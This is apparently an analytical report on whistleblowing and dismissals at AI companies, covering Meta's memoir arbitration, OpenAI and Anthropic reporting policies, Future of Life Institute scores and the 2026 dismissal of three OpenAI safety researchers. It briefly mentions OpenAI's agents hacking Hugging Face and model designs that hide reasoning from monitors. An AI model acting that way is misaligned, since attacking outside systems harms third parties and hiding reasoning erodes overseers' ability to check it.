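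On 25 June 2026 Wynn-Williams sued Meta in a federal court in California. Her *Complaint* (2026) argues that she signed under duress, that the order is an unconstitutional restraint on speech, and that Meta had publicly promised not to enforce arbitration terms like hers. Meta is also seeking damages from her, which she puts at untold millions of dollars and says she does not have the money to pay. Meta called the suit a last attempt to avoid the process she had agreed to. *Facebook Whistleblower Fights For Right To Promote Memoir* (Eslinger, 2026) reports that Meta relied on her acceptance of the $780,000 at a hearing in August.

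On 4 September a judge ruled in Meta's favour, finding that Wynn-Williams had given up her right to challenge the order in court by taking a full part in the arbitration for more than a year before she sued (Atkins, 2026, *Ex-Facebook Exec Must Arbitrate Memoir Publicity Fight*). The judge did not endorse either side's account of the book. The dispute stayed with the arbitrator, who had planned a full hearing for October 2026.

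### Why one company retreated and the other did not

The most important difference is probably that OpenAI depended on researchers whom its competitors were eager to hire. The scarcity of such people isn't the whole explanation, because Meta needs them too. The arbitration order did not stop Meta from hiring a number of leading AI researchers from its rivals a few months later, in the summer of 2025, with some extraordinarily large pay offers. The recruits may not have cared about a policy executive's memoir, or Meta may have had to pay more because of its reputation.

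OpenAI's exit papers threatened employees' vested equity. Everyone who held equity would eventually face the same choice, so even staff with no complaint about safety had a selfish reason to be angry. Vox's sources described a firestorm inside the company. Meta employees who read about Wynn-Williams could conclude that her case was relevant only to people who take severance and then write a book. If this explanation is right, we can infer little from OpenAI's quick retreat about how a developer will behave when it mistreats a single dissenter and everyone else's pay is safe.

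OpenAI's position was harder to defend because it had said that it was building AI to benefit all humanity and that it welcomed outside scrutiny. Anthropic, which made similar claims, also backed down, even though its terms were milder. But a stated ideal is not enough to make a company back down. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, has publicly defended people's freedom to say things that others dislike, and critics have quoted this against the company with no visible effect. Ideals probably restrain an employer most when its staff took the job because of them.

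Clear documents helped the former staff in OpenAI's dispute and the company in Meta's. OpenAI's papers stated the threat plainly above executives' signatures, so the company could deny almost nothing, which pushed q close to 1. The papers also looked legally weak. In Meta's case, the clearest evidence is the agreement Wynn-Williams signed and the $780,000 she received. Meta could hope to collect damages from her, so S, the expected legal cost of enforcing the promise, may have been close to zero or negative.

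OpenAI also had less to lose by conceding. By its own account it had never cancelled any equity, so it gave up a threat it had not carried out. It did lose the silence the threat had secured, but much of that was gone once the terms were public. Meta had less to gain from silencing this author once her book was on sale. It may have worried that retreating would encourage others who had signed similar agreements to write their own memoirs. That would be a rational motive for keeping up an unpopular fight, though Meta has not given it as a reason.

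The two companies differ in too many ways to tell which difference was decisive. But press attention does not always lead a developer to drop a silence agreement, since Meta kept its agreement for a year and a half after the press noticed it.

### What former staff still cannot reveal

None of these concessions ended confidentiality agreements. Kokotajlo refused to sign anything when he left OpenAI, but he was still bound by the confidentiality terms he had accepted when he joined. OpenAI released other former staff from their non-disparagement obligations but not from their duty of confidentiality, and Anthropic's promise also concerned non-disparagement. Every frontier developer still requires staff to protect its non-public information.

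A former employee whom OpenAI has released from a non-disparagement clause can now say that managers ignored a safety problem, but a confidentiality agreement may still bar them from publishing the test result or message that would prove it. Ending non-disparagement clauses therefore raises p, because more people can speak, but broad confidentiality agreements keep q low, because those people can't publish their evidence.

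## Published reporting policies and hotlines

A former employee who cannot publish their evidence might have done better to report the problem while still at the company, if someone there would have investigated it and nobody would have punished them. Staff and outsiders can judge this better if they know the company's reporting rules. OpenAI published its rules in October 2024, and Anthropic published part of its own in December 2025. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had released only fragments by 3 June 2026, the cut-off date for the *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which the nonprofit Future of Life Institute grades AI companies on safety.

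### Two kinds of concern at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (12 January 2026) separates misconduct from AI safety concerns. Misconduct mostly means breaking a law or a company policy, including fraud, harassment, retaliation and intentional violations of OpenAI's safety rules. An AI safety concern is any good-faith worry that the company's technology could harm customers or society, so staff can report a danger even if it breaks no law. Examples include weak testing before a launch and non-compliance with the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's published rules for handling dangerous capabilities.

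At OpenAI, people can report misconduct to a manager, to the human resources, legal, compliance or security teams, or to the Integrity Line, a hotline that accepts anonymous reports. After a check for conflicts of interest, one of several internal teams investigates. OpenAI aims to acknowledge a report within two business days and normally promises an update within 30 days. The investigator decides whether anyone broke a rule, then agrees on the outcome and any discipline with "the appropriate manager".

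OpenAI prefers staff to raise AI safety concerns in ordinary discussion, because judging them takes a lot of context. Anyone who wants to go further can use the Integrity Line or write to Compliance, which consults experts and checks whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. If they are, Compliance can take no further action. Otherwise, it can pass the concern to senior leadership, an internal safety advisory group or the board's safety committee. OpenAI says this process is "not considered a formal investigation" and sets no deadlines for it.

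At OpenAI, a researcher who thinks a launch is reckless can have someone check that the decision-makers have heard the argument, but cannot demand an independent decision on whether it is right. OpenAI has a reasonable case for this limit, since a compliance officer is in no position to overrule engineers on a technical question and people disagree in good faith about many launches. But in the most serious disputes, the decision-makers have often already heard the objection and rejected it, so checking that they heard it adds little.

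OpenAI does not name anyone who would judge a complaint against its chief executive. The conflict check should keep an accused executive away from the case, and the company may notify the board's audit committee of serious allegations. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that advises staff at AI companies, pointed out in *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) that the company had not committed to a separate process for complaints about senior leaders or to a right of appeal. The Future of Life Institute nevertheless gave OpenAI full marks for having a channel for complaints about executives, perhaps because OpenAI had told the institute that staff can report to a board member.

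### Anonymity, retaliation and going outside

OpenAI says it has no access to metadata that could identify anonymous users of the Integrity Line. Compliance staff can still send those users questions through the system.

OpenAI's ban on retaliation includes subtle treatment, such as deliberately isolating someone, but excludes "honest feedback or performance management". A company needs to be able to give a critic a bad review when the work is bad, but the same exception could also permit the kind of quiet penalty that some Boeing staff described. OpenAI itself decides whether a given action was performance management or retaliation.

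OpenAI staff may report to any public authority, including Congress and California's attorney general, without telling the company first. However, OpenAI counts media leaks as misconduct, and it treats taking documents out of its computer systems as theft unless the law protects the act. It acknowledges only in its appendix for the European Union that the law may protect someone who goes to the media, for example when the danger is imminent. OpenAI (2026) defends its ban on revealing trade secrets by citing the technology's implications for national security.

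Staff who give confidential material to an outside safety evaluator without permission may be breaking the rules, even if they mean to warn about a danger, because the evaluator is not a public authority. After the October 2026 dismissals at OpenAI, Diario TI's *OpenAI despide a tres empleados y alega manejo indebido de información sensible* (2026) noted that the January policy forbids both retaliation and unauthorised disclosure. The company and the dismissed employees could therefore both cite the policy.

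### From three pages to thirteen

OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2024) was much shorter and vaguer.

| Subject | October 2024 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 3 pages | 13 pages |
| Safety worries that break no rule | Go to the team responsible for the decision | Compliance reviews them with experts and may send them to the board's safety committee |
| Deadlines | None | For misconduct, 2 business days to acknowledge and 30 days to update |
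| Check for later retaliation | None | Possible, 30 to 45 days after some cases close |
| Reports to public authorities | OpenAI does not prohibit them | OpenAI promises protection from retaliation for them |
| Tracing anonymous reporters | Staff must not try | OpenAI has no access to the metadata |

The change in the last row is partly a step backwards. The 2024 ban forbade managers from identifying a complainant by asking around. The new policy has no such ban, and its promise about metadata does not prevent this, although its European appendix forbids revealing a person's identity without their consent.

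The change for safety concerns is also smaller than it looks, because Compliance may still conclude that a concern involves a business or policy decision that the right people are already making. But someone outside the responsible team must now review and track the concern, and it could reach the board.

AIWI had reviewed the 2024 version of OpenAI's reporting policy with specialists in whistleblowing law and sent OpenAI its findings. By AIWI's count, the new version fully or partly addressed eight of its thirteen recommendations, including three of the five it considered critical. OpenAI said the revision was already under way when the findings arrived. A California law requiring large developers to run an anonymous channel had also just taken effect, and OpenAI's new policy links to it. Criticism may have improved the details, but OpenAI would have had to revisit its rules that winter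 anyway.

### Anthropic's narrower policy

Anthropic's published policy covers only suspected breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own rules for managing dangerous models. Other misconduct falls under unpublished internal policies. According to AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025), staff could report anonymously through third-party software, and their reports went to the Responsible Scaling Officer, a post then held by co-founder Jared Kaplan. A complaint about Kaplan would have gone to the company's president, another co-founder.

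The policy covers only breaches of one document, which Anthropic can rewrite. It did so in February 2026, and the Future of Life Institute urged it to restore commitments to pause development that the rewrite had weakened. Once a developer drops a commitment, employees can no longer report a failure to follow it as a breach. An employee who thought dropping it was dangerous would have to raise that concern some other way. Anthropic told the institute that staff can also report credible safety concerns that don't involve a breach of a specific policy, but outsiders cannot check how this works because the internal policy is not public.

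Anthropic (2026) posted a revised version of its reporting policy on 24 March, a month after giving it to staff. The revision added reporting channels and a way to ask informally whether something might be a breach. The informal option is sensible because many people who notice a problem are unsure whether it counts, and a formal accusation is a big step.

### The companies that kept their policies private

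Google's public code of conduct lists ways to raise concerns and forbids retaliation, but its detailed policies are internal. Meta's code refers to a whistleblower policy that only its staff can read. Meta told the Future of Life Institute that it was also developing a separate channel for catastrophic AI risks. Reports would ultimately go to an internal governance body, the director of alignment and risk, and the chief AI officer, who runs the work that such a report would probably criticise. xAI has said that its employees may tell government agencies about imminent threats to public safety, but it has published no policy.

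These companies have said little about why they keep their policies private. In 2025, the Future of Life Institute asked firms with private policies for their reasons, and xAI gave none. Anthropic, which had not yet published its policy, answered that it expected to share more soon. Meta replied in 2026 that its staff could read the full policy and the public could read a summary. For Transformer's December 2025 article *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, a journalist asked Meta and Google's parent company, Alphabet, about publishing their policies, but neither answered.

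Executives worry that staff will give away trade secrets and call it whistleblowing, according to Transformer. The Information reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and others made the same argument when lobbying against laws with whistleblower protections. This is a fair argument for limiting what staff may disclose, but it doesn't explain why a company would hide the name of the department that handles complaints. AIWI argues that whistleblowing policies contain no trade secrets, and points out that ASML, which makes chipmaking machines, publishes its own.

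A likelier motive for withholding a policy is that critics could quote it against a company that broke it. None of the companies has given this reason. Publication would raise q in the earlier inequality, because a dismissed employee who can point to the broken clause is easier to believe. If so, companies have a reason to avoid publication because it would make them more accountable.

### Whether outside pressure produced the policies

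OpenAI opened the Integrity Line in April 2024, a month before the scandal over its exit agreements. The scandal therefore cannot explain the hotline, but it may well be why OpenAI published its policy five months after the scandal. Transformer makes that connection and raises the question of how much of the policy's first version was public relations.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) asked developers fifteen questions about whistleblowing, and in July 2025 the institute reported that only OpenAI had published a full policy. On 30 July, AIWI launched a campaign for the publication of whistleblowing policies, aimed at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and the French developer Mistral. Its supporters included WIN (2025), an international network of whistleblowing organisations. One AI company responded with a cease-and-desist letter. AIWI's founder, Karl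 Koch, would not name the company because he still hoped to work with it.

Anthropic published its partial policy that December. The other four companies without a published policy when the campaign began, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Mistral, still had not published theirs ten months later, in the following June. AIWI praised Anthropic as the first to publish without pressure from regulators or a scandal. That is probably too generous, since California had passed its law in September, though the law required a reporting channel, not a published policy. Anthropic also has more to gain than most companies from looking careful, which makes it easy for this kind of campaign to influence.

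The institute also scores the quality of each company's policy out of 10, using 29 criteria in five groups. The earlier scores come from the Future of Life Institute's *Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025).

| Company | Policy public by June 2026? | Score, November 2025 | Score, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | In part | 4.7 | 5.7 |
| Google DeepMind | No | 4.9 | 5.6 |
| OpenAI | Yes | 4.8 | 5.4 |
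| Meta | No | 2.2 | 4.7 |
| xAI | No | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Meta's score more than doubled, but some of the improvement must come from Meta describing rules it already had. Meta had not answered the 2025 survey, and the institute gives zero wherever it has no information. The institute also warned that Meta's continued enforcement of a non-disparagement agreement undermined its score. Still, getting Meta to answer was a small success. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, told Fortune (2025) that companies had begun to take the index more seriously, citing Google's openness about its whistleblower policy. Google had answered the questions but did not publish the policy.

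The top three scores are too close to rank. In 2025 the institute gave OpenAI 10 for letting investigators exchange messages with anonymous reporters. In 2026 it gave OpenAI 0 on the same criterion, although OpenAI explicitly promises this in its new policy. The criterion is one of eight in one of five groups, so restoring the 10 would add 10 ÷ 8 ÷ 5 = 0.25 to OpenAI's overall score, bringing it level with Google.

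Companies' own answers also need checking. The 2026 survey asked whether policies protect staff who go to outsiders such as regulators, journalists or civil-society groups when internal channels fail. OpenAI chose the answer for full protection and added that its policy specifically protects reports to government agencies. Its published policy treats leaks to journalists as misconduct. Outsiders can see this mismatch because OpenAI published its policy, but they can't check Google's or Meta's answers in the same way. A flawed published policy may therefore attract more criticism than a worse private one, which is unfair to the companies that publish.

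### The numbers that nobody publishes

Staff can learn from a published policy what the company has promised, and outsiders can see what is missing, but neither can tell from it whether managers keep the promises. AIWI also warns that such policies usually give American employees no rights they could enforce in court, because most have contracts that let their employer dismiss them at will.

According to US Securities and Exchange Commission figures cited by AIWI, about 75% of successful whistleblowers had first raised the matter inside their company, but such people made up 95% of the documented retaliation cases. If 1,000 whistleblowers and 100 retaliation cases were divided in those proportions, employers would have retaliated against 95 of the 750 who started inside (12.7%) and 5 of the 250 who went straight to the agency (2%). This sixfold gap is only illustrative, because the 75% and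 95% figures describe different groups of people. Part of the gap must also arise because employers often don't know who went to the agency. But the figures do suggest that a badly run internal channel can be worse for the people who use it than no channel at all.

Outsiders judging a channel would want to know how many reports it received, how many the company upheld, how long cases took, and how many retaliation complaints succeeded. The Future of Life Institute gave all nine companies in its 2026 index a zero for measuring and reporting such figures, and noted that Microsoft, Volkswagen and Siemens publish whistleblowing statistics every year. Anthropic has come closest among AI developers to disclosing such figures. According to AIWI, it once informally shared information about how its channel was used with the evaluator METR, and it has committed to internal and external reviews of whether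 it follows its policy.

Such figures would be easy to misread. Suppose two developers each employ 5,000 people. One receives 60 reports in a year, 20 of them anonymous, and upholds 15. The other receives three, all anonymous, and upholds none. The first company's figures are more reassuring, because companies with more hotline reports have tended to face fewer later lawsuits, and it is a bad sign if nobody will give their name. A count of upheld retaliation claims also means little if the company judges those claims itself, as Wells Fargo did. Anonymous staff surveys would help. The institute suggests a standard of at least 70% of staff agreeing that they can raise safety concerns without fear. England's health service, which publishes a similar figure every year, roughly meets that standard.

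In September 2026 OpenAI moved closer to reporting outcomes, though only for the behaviour of its models. Any employee can flag a case in which a model acted against its instructions or safety limits, and investigators decide whether to publish it. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* describes a target of six business days for simple cases and twelve for those needing a little more work, with no fixed timetable for complex ones. OpenAI released six reports at launch. The framework is an improvement because an employee's warning can now reach the public without a leak. But OpenAI's own teams choose what to release, and the framework would be more convincing if the company also published how many cases staff flagged and how many it decided to keep private.

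## Dismissals of staff who had raised safety concerns

Around 1 October 2026, within weeks of launching that framework, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. The company says they broke its rules on sensitive information, and the researchers say this was a pretext. The public evidence does not show who is right. But OpenAI almost certainly expected the dismissals to become news and many people to believe the researchers, so the case is a good test of whether the prospect of bad publicity is enough to stop an employer from dismissing such staff.

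### What the three had worked on and criticised

A 2025 paper led by Balesni and Korbak, with Wang among its co-authors, argued that developers should keep a model's chain of thought readable. All three went on to work at OpenAI, and their letter of 8 October 2026, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, describes their work there. Korbak looked for the cause of a drop in readability in the company's Astra models. He was also the technical contact for METR when it investigated how OpenAI's agents had hacked the software company Hugging Face in July 2026. Balesni tested whether models pursue the aims their developers intend, and also worked on the Hugging Face investigation. Wang helped lead the programme that writes safety cases, which are structured arguments that a model is safe enough to use.

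All of them had voiced their concerns publicly. Among the posts that Zvi collected, Wang wrote that the danger of rushing towards AI that improves itself was hard to overstate, and Balesni, naming his employer, put the chance that AI kills all humans above 10%. Korbak wrote that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did, and very happy that he was allowed to say so. His post slightly supports OpenAI's side of the argument, since it shows that the company had tolerated blunt public criticism from at least one of the people it later dismissed.

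They had argued inside the company about model designs and how much outsiders should see. In August, according to Hindustan Times, Balesni and some colleagues wrote a proposal that developers agree not to pursue designs that hide a model's reasoning. It resembled an earlier one by Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist of the safety nonprofit Redwood Research. Balesni discussed the proposal with a board member and a senior executive. He says that OpenAI authorised him to talk to Greenblatt, and that he removed company secrets before sending Greenblatt a copy.

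Korbak argued that METR would get too little access to investigate the hack properly. Mia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, wanted to keep outside groups from seeing the company's intellectual property. OpenAI settled on a limited inquiry, and METR brought in Greenblatt as a contractor to help read the logs. By the end of the summer, two of the three had work reasons to be in touch with Greenblatt.

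### The leak inquiry

On 1 September The Information reported that Astra used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI's chief scientist called the report "confused", but within weeks the company told staff it was looking for the source. Security officers called in Balesni, Korbak and Wang, among others. Balesni says the officers named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker and asked to see their chats with him on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

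The officers asked the three to unlock their personal phones and found that some had set their messages to Greenblatt to disappear. A week later, OpenAI called the three into separate 2 p.m. meetings and dismissed them. Korbak said that the head of safety told him the company no longer trusted him, and that a guard took his badge and walked him out (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*).

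All three say they got no written explanation of what they had mishandled. The reasons they say they heard differ, and each could be checked against different records.

| Researcher | Reason, by the researcher's account | The researcher's answer | Records that would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak | How he communicated with METR, including through unapproved channels | Talking to METR was his job, and the company was still writing the rules | The rules in force that summer; internal chat logs |
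| Balesni | Talking too much to outside safety groups, with a hint that he had leaked secrets | He had permission, kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details | The permission; the version of the proposal he sent |
| Wang | Repeatedly opening an executive's email | The access was left over from recruiting work; she opened a sensitive email by accident and reported it within minutes | Mail logs; her requests to have the access removed |

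Wang's case looks the easiest to check, because mail systems usually record which messages someone opened and whether they forwarded any. A count alone would not be enough, though, because according to the letter the executive's messages arrived unlabeled among Wang's own. An OpenAI spokeswoman told the Wall Street Journal that the access itself was not the problem, which leaves the actual problem unclear.

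The disappearing messages are harder to assess. Korbak called them a basic security practice throughout Silicon Valley, and many people there use them. But an investigator looking for a leak can't use a suspect's deleted conversations with an outsider to clear the suspect either. OpenAI says that it had not approved Signal and that using it was not the only reason for the dismissals. Greenblatt and the three researchers deny giving secrets to The Information. The letter adds that the article damaged the researchers' own efforts to get developers to agree on limits, so they had no motive to cause it. That is plausible, though leakers sometimes misjudge the consequences.

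### The letter and OpenAI's reply

The Wall Street Journal reported the dismissals on 1 October, and OpenAI confirmed that it had parted ways with three people without naming them. A week later the three published their letter to the company's Safety and Security Committee and two of its advisory bodies. They did not ask for their jobs back. Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI to keep its September promise to embed outside auditors, to stop pursuing developments that make models harder to monitor, and to say clearly how staff may work with outside safety groups.

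In a post accompanying the letter, Balesni said more bluntly that OpenAI had fired them for "prioritizing safety over the near-term interest of OpenAI as a corporation", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*.

OpenAI answered the next day with a statement, which appears in full in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. The company denied that the decisions had anything to do with safety concerns and said that an investigation had found a breach of trust beyond what the letter described. It did not say what this breach was, or whether it had told the researchers about it. It told KJZZ that the three had violated policies more than once, and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. The letter mentions a rumour about a shared board-level memo,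 which the researchers say nobody at OpenAI ever raised with them. It is unclear whether this is the further breach.

OpenAI also said it would continue to be "extremely forgiving" of good-faith mistakes. This is hard to reconcile with Wang's account, in which she made one such mistake and reported it at once. Either more happened than she describes, or the company is less forgiving than it claims.

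### How to tell a pretext from a real reason

American courts often test for pretext using steps from a 1973 Supreme Court case, McDonnell Douglas v. Green. The employee first shows enough to make retaliation plausible, usually that they raised a protected concern and that the employer punished them soon afterwards. The employer then has to state a legitimate reason, and the employee has to show that this reason is false or was not the real one. California's test is easier for whistleblowers, who have to show only that their complaint contributed to the dismissal. The employer must then show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

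Outsiders judging a dismissal need much the same evidence as a court. A written reason dated the day of the dismissal is valuable because it records the employer's explanation before anyone knows which parts will be challenged. Courts often treat a later change in that explanation as a sign of pretext. Korbak says OpenAI told him it was dismissing him for the way he communicated with METR. Forlini reports that when OpenAI described a pattern of misconduct to Fortune, it did not link the dismissals to communication with METR. OpenAI may have changed its explanation, or Korbak may have misunderstood a short and unpleasant conversation. A dismissal letter would show which of these happened, but the researchers say there isn't one.

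How OpenAI treated comparable staff would be stronger evidence still. Suppose, as an invented example, that the inquiry found six employees who had exchanged disappearing messages with outside researchers, that three of the six were prominent critics, and that OpenAI dismissed only those three. If criticism had played no part and the six were otherwise alike, the chance that the three dismissed would be exactly the three critics is 1 in 20, because there are 20 ways to choose three people from six. If OpenAI had dismissed all six, or if only the three critics had used such messages, the comparison would provide no evidence about whether criticism played a part. OpenAI has the real numbers but has not published them.

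Security staff questioned other people, and 394 OpenAI employees had signed the petition for slower development by the time the letter came out. There is no sign that OpenAI dismissed anyone merely for signing. So the company does not seem to punish everyone who publicly disagrees with it, which counts somewhat in its favour. But the more relevant comparison is with staff who were as close to outside evaluators as Korbak and Balesni but had never criticised anything.

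The publicly known timing looks bad, because the three were dismissed less than three weeks after Sam Altman promised outside evaluators employee-like access, and they were still arguing for that access. But timing is weak evidence when the person is a constant critic. Someone who raises an objection every fortnight will always have raised one within the 14 days before being dismissed, whatever the reason for the dismissal. The dates also fit OpenAI's account, since the dismissals came a month after the leak that set off the inquiry.

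OpenAI's own security team carried out the inquiry, and no outside body has published a finding. The Safety and Security Committee received the letter and could have hired a law firm to read the file, but it has not announced doing so. METR declined to comment when KJZZ asked about the dismissals, and it was too involved to be a neutral judge. Outsiders can properly examine only the timing, which is the least useful of the four kinds of evidence here.

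### Why an employer may say so little

OpenAI may have good reasons for its silence besides protecting the secrecy of its model designs. A company that publicly accuses a former employee of misconduct may face a defamation suit, and even if the accusation is true, proving it takes time and money. If the inquiry into the article was still open, the company would not have wanted the article's source to learn what the investigators knew. Its lawyers would also have warned that anything it said in October might be used in a lawsuit the following year.

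Publicly explaining a dismissal can also harm the former employee. In February 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed a safety executive who had opposed the release of erotica on ChatGPT. OpenAI said she had sexually discriminated against a male colleague. She called this "absolutely false", according to KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week*. Although OpenAI's explanation was specific, outsiders still had only her word against the company's, and such an accusation can damage someone's reputation for the rest of their career.

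These reasons explain why a company would say little to the public, but most don't explain why it would say little to the researchers themselves. An employer doesn't invade Wang's privacy by writing to Wang, and a private letter can describe the offence in general terms without revealing secrets. Balesni has publicly invited OpenAI to write to the three with any specific concerns, and predicted that it would not. The company may still not want to reveal how it detects leaks, or to give a written reason that a plaintiff's lawyer could attack. The legal concern applies to innocent and guilty employers alike, because American law mostly lets companies dismiss people without giving a reason.

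This silence makes retaliation hard to prove. If the employer never states a reason, nobody can check that reason against its later statements or its treatment of other people. A lawsuit would force the employer to give a reason and usually to hand over documents, but the dismissed employee has to decide whether to take on the expense before seeing any of them. Meanwhile, the public loses interest. In a post that Zvi quotes, former OpenAI employee Girish Sastry accused the company of giving vague explanations in the expectation that people would forget.

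An independent reviewer, such as a retired judge, could get around most of the difficulty. The reviewer could read the investigation file in confidence, hear from the three, and publish a page on whether the evidence supported dismissal and whether OpenAI had treated similar cases the same way. That would expose no designs and little private information. OpenAI might still refuse for a respectable reason, such as not wanting to reopen dismissals after every outcry. But a review would be a small burden compared with the distrust OpenAI faces now, and if its evidence is as good as it says, the reviewer would probably find in its favor.

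### What the outcry changed

On 7 October, the day before the letter appeared publicly, an OpenAI research leader told staff in a memo that the company "strongly" agreed with the letter's recommendations. In a public statement on 9 October, OpenAI praised the researchers' work and their willingness to challenge ideas, but stood by the decision to dismiss them.

The researchers have received no known remedy. OpenAI endorsed the warning but did nothing for the critics, which is roughly the reverse of what the studies of share prices led us to expect. They suggested that publicity would help the critic more than the warning. The contrast means little, though, because agreeing with a recommendation is easy until someone has to act on it. Zvi points out that OpenAI would have expressed support for these proposals whether or not it meant it, so the endorsement should hardly change anyone's mind.

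There has been some progress on written rules. In November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors. One of them, Apollo Research, said that if an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance approaches the assessors, they must involve the company before having a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI says that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. With a rule like this, Korbak would at least have known what was expected of him. But it is of little use to an employee whose complaint is about OpenAI, because they will not want the company involved before they talk to an assessor.

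The practices that the letter complained about have changed less. Zvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that all three researchers regard the agreements as a retreat from Altman's promise. OpenAI says it expects the relationships to deepen. The company has also said that the whole industry, itself included, needs to make a commitment on monitorability, but it has not announced a binding one.

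On 29 October, twenty House Democrats, led by Greg Casar of Texas, wrote to Altman. They asked what the three had shared, with whom, why that justified dismissal, and whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups. They also wanted a promise that it would not dismiss staff who shared safety information. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, reports that the letter had eleven sets of questions and a deadline of 13 November.

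No answer from OpenAI had become public by early December, though the company may have replied privately. It had answered an earlier letter from Rep. Greg Casar in August, but his office called that answer insufficient. The signatories belonged to the minority party, so they could embarrass OpenAI but not compel it to answer. Democrats take control of both houses on 3 January 2027 and gain the power to issue subpoenas, as Hendrix and Jackson (2026) note in *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*. A committee could then demand the investigation file, which no journalist has been able to get.

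The lawmakers' letter, which is meant to help the three, describes them as apparent whistleblowers whom OpenAI dismissed for sharing information with an outside safety group. Their own account differs slightly. They say that they never shared confidential information and that talking to outsiders was part of their jobs. If that is right, they were dissenters doing authorised work, and calling them whistleblowers partly concedes the accusation against them.

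### Gebru and Mitchell at Google

The best-known earlier dismissals in AI were at Google, where Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell led a team studying AI ethics. In late 2020 managers told Gebru to withdraw a paper on the risks of large language models or remove Google employees' names from it. She replied with conditions, including being told who had reviewed the paper, and said she would agree on a date to leave if Google could not meet them. She had also emailed colleagues to criticise the company's record on diversity.

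On 2 December Google told Gebru that it was accepting her resignation immediately, and that parts of her email to colleagues were inconsistent with what it expected of a manager. Gebru said she had not resigned and that Google had fired her. Jeff Dean, who ran Google's AI research, said the paper had ignored relevant work and its authors had not left enough time for review.

Unlike the OpenAI case, this one left a written record, much of which soon reached the press. "Resignation" is a strained description of what it shows, because Gebru had proposed to discuss a departure date if talks failed, and Google chose the date itself and cited her email as a separate grievance. The record doesn't show whether the paper or the email mattered more to Google. Both were forms of dissent, but only the paper was about the dangers of AI.

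Nearly 2,700 Google employees signed a letter protesting Timnit Gebru's departure from the company. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, apologised that it had led some staff to question their place at Google and promised a review, but the company did not reinstate her.

Mitchell publicly criticised Google's treatment of Gebru. Google locked her out of her work account in January 2021 and dismissed her on 19 February, eleven weeks after Gebru's departure. The company said she had broken its code of conduct and security policies by moving confidential documents and other employees' private data out of its systems. According to press reports at the time, she had been using software to search her own messages for evidence of how Google had treated Gebru. Mitchell said she had tried to use her position to raise concerns about race and gender inequity and about Gebru's firing.

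If those reports are right, both accounts could be largely true. Mitchell may have broken a real security rule to collect evidence of what she considered retaliation. A dissenter needs documents to be believed, but taking them gives the employer a reason for dismissal that would be legitimate in most other circumstances. Google has not published how it treated comparable staff, so it is unclear whether it would have dismissed a less troublesome manager for the same thing.

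On the day it dismissed Mitchell, Google told staff that it had finished its review of Gebru's exit. It promised changes to how it handled some departures and reviewed research, but did not publish the findings. Samy Bengio, a senior manager who had supported both women, resigned that spring, and a leading conference on fairness in computing suspended Google's sponsorship, but neither woman got her job back.

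### Aschenbrenner at OpenAI

In April 2024 OpenAI dismissed two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information. The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks* described Aschenbrenner as an ally of Ilya Sutskever, who had joined the board's failed attempt to remove Altman five months earlier. Silicon UK noted that nobody outside the company yet knew what the two had allegedly leaked.

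Aschenbrenner gave his side that June, in an interview that Zvi discussed in *OpenAI #8*. He said he had written a memo warning that OpenAI's security was too weak to stop foreign spies from stealing its most important secrets, and that the company gave him a formal warning for sharing it with some board members after a serious security incident. The leak, he said, was a document about preparing for advanced AI that he had sent to three outside researchers for comments after removing what he thought was sensitive. He said that this was normal at OpenAI, and that the company told him it was dismissing him, rather than warning him again, because of the memo. OpenAI said that his concerns did not lead to his departure, and that it disagreed with many of his claims about its work.

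In this case the researcher says OpenAI told him exactly what he was dismissed for. Zvi argues that this made the company look worse, and suggests that it may have influenced how OpenAI handled the dismissals of 2026. A specific reason helps an employer only if outsiders agree that the offence was serious enough. People who hear that an employee was dismissed for sending a planning document to three researchers may ask whether everyone did that, a question that doesn't arise if the company says only that he breached its trust.

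The 2024 and 2026 dismissals are similar enough for the resemblance to count as some evidence. Both times, OpenAI dismissed safety researchers who had annoyed its leaders and said they had shared information with outsiders, and the researchers said such sharing was normal. OpenAI's critics see a habit of using a loosely enforced rule against inconvenient people. A defender could answer that safety researchers talk to outsiders far more than most staff do, so they will break rules about it more often even if the company enforces them evenly.

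### The suits against Figure AI and xAI

Figure AI, which makes humanoid robots, dismissed its head of product safety, Robert Gruendel, in September 2025. He sued the company in a federal court in California that November. He says he warned executives that the robots were strong enough to fracture a human skull, and that the company cut back a safety plan it had shown to investors. The dismissal came days after what he describes as his most direct written complaints.

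According to his complaint, Figure attributed the dismissal to a change in business direction. After he sued, a spokesperson said that the company had dismissed him for poor performance and would discredit his allegations in court. A court may well ask why the two explanations differ. The reason may be innocent, since managers often give a bland reason to spare someone's feelings and then have to explain themselves when the person sues.

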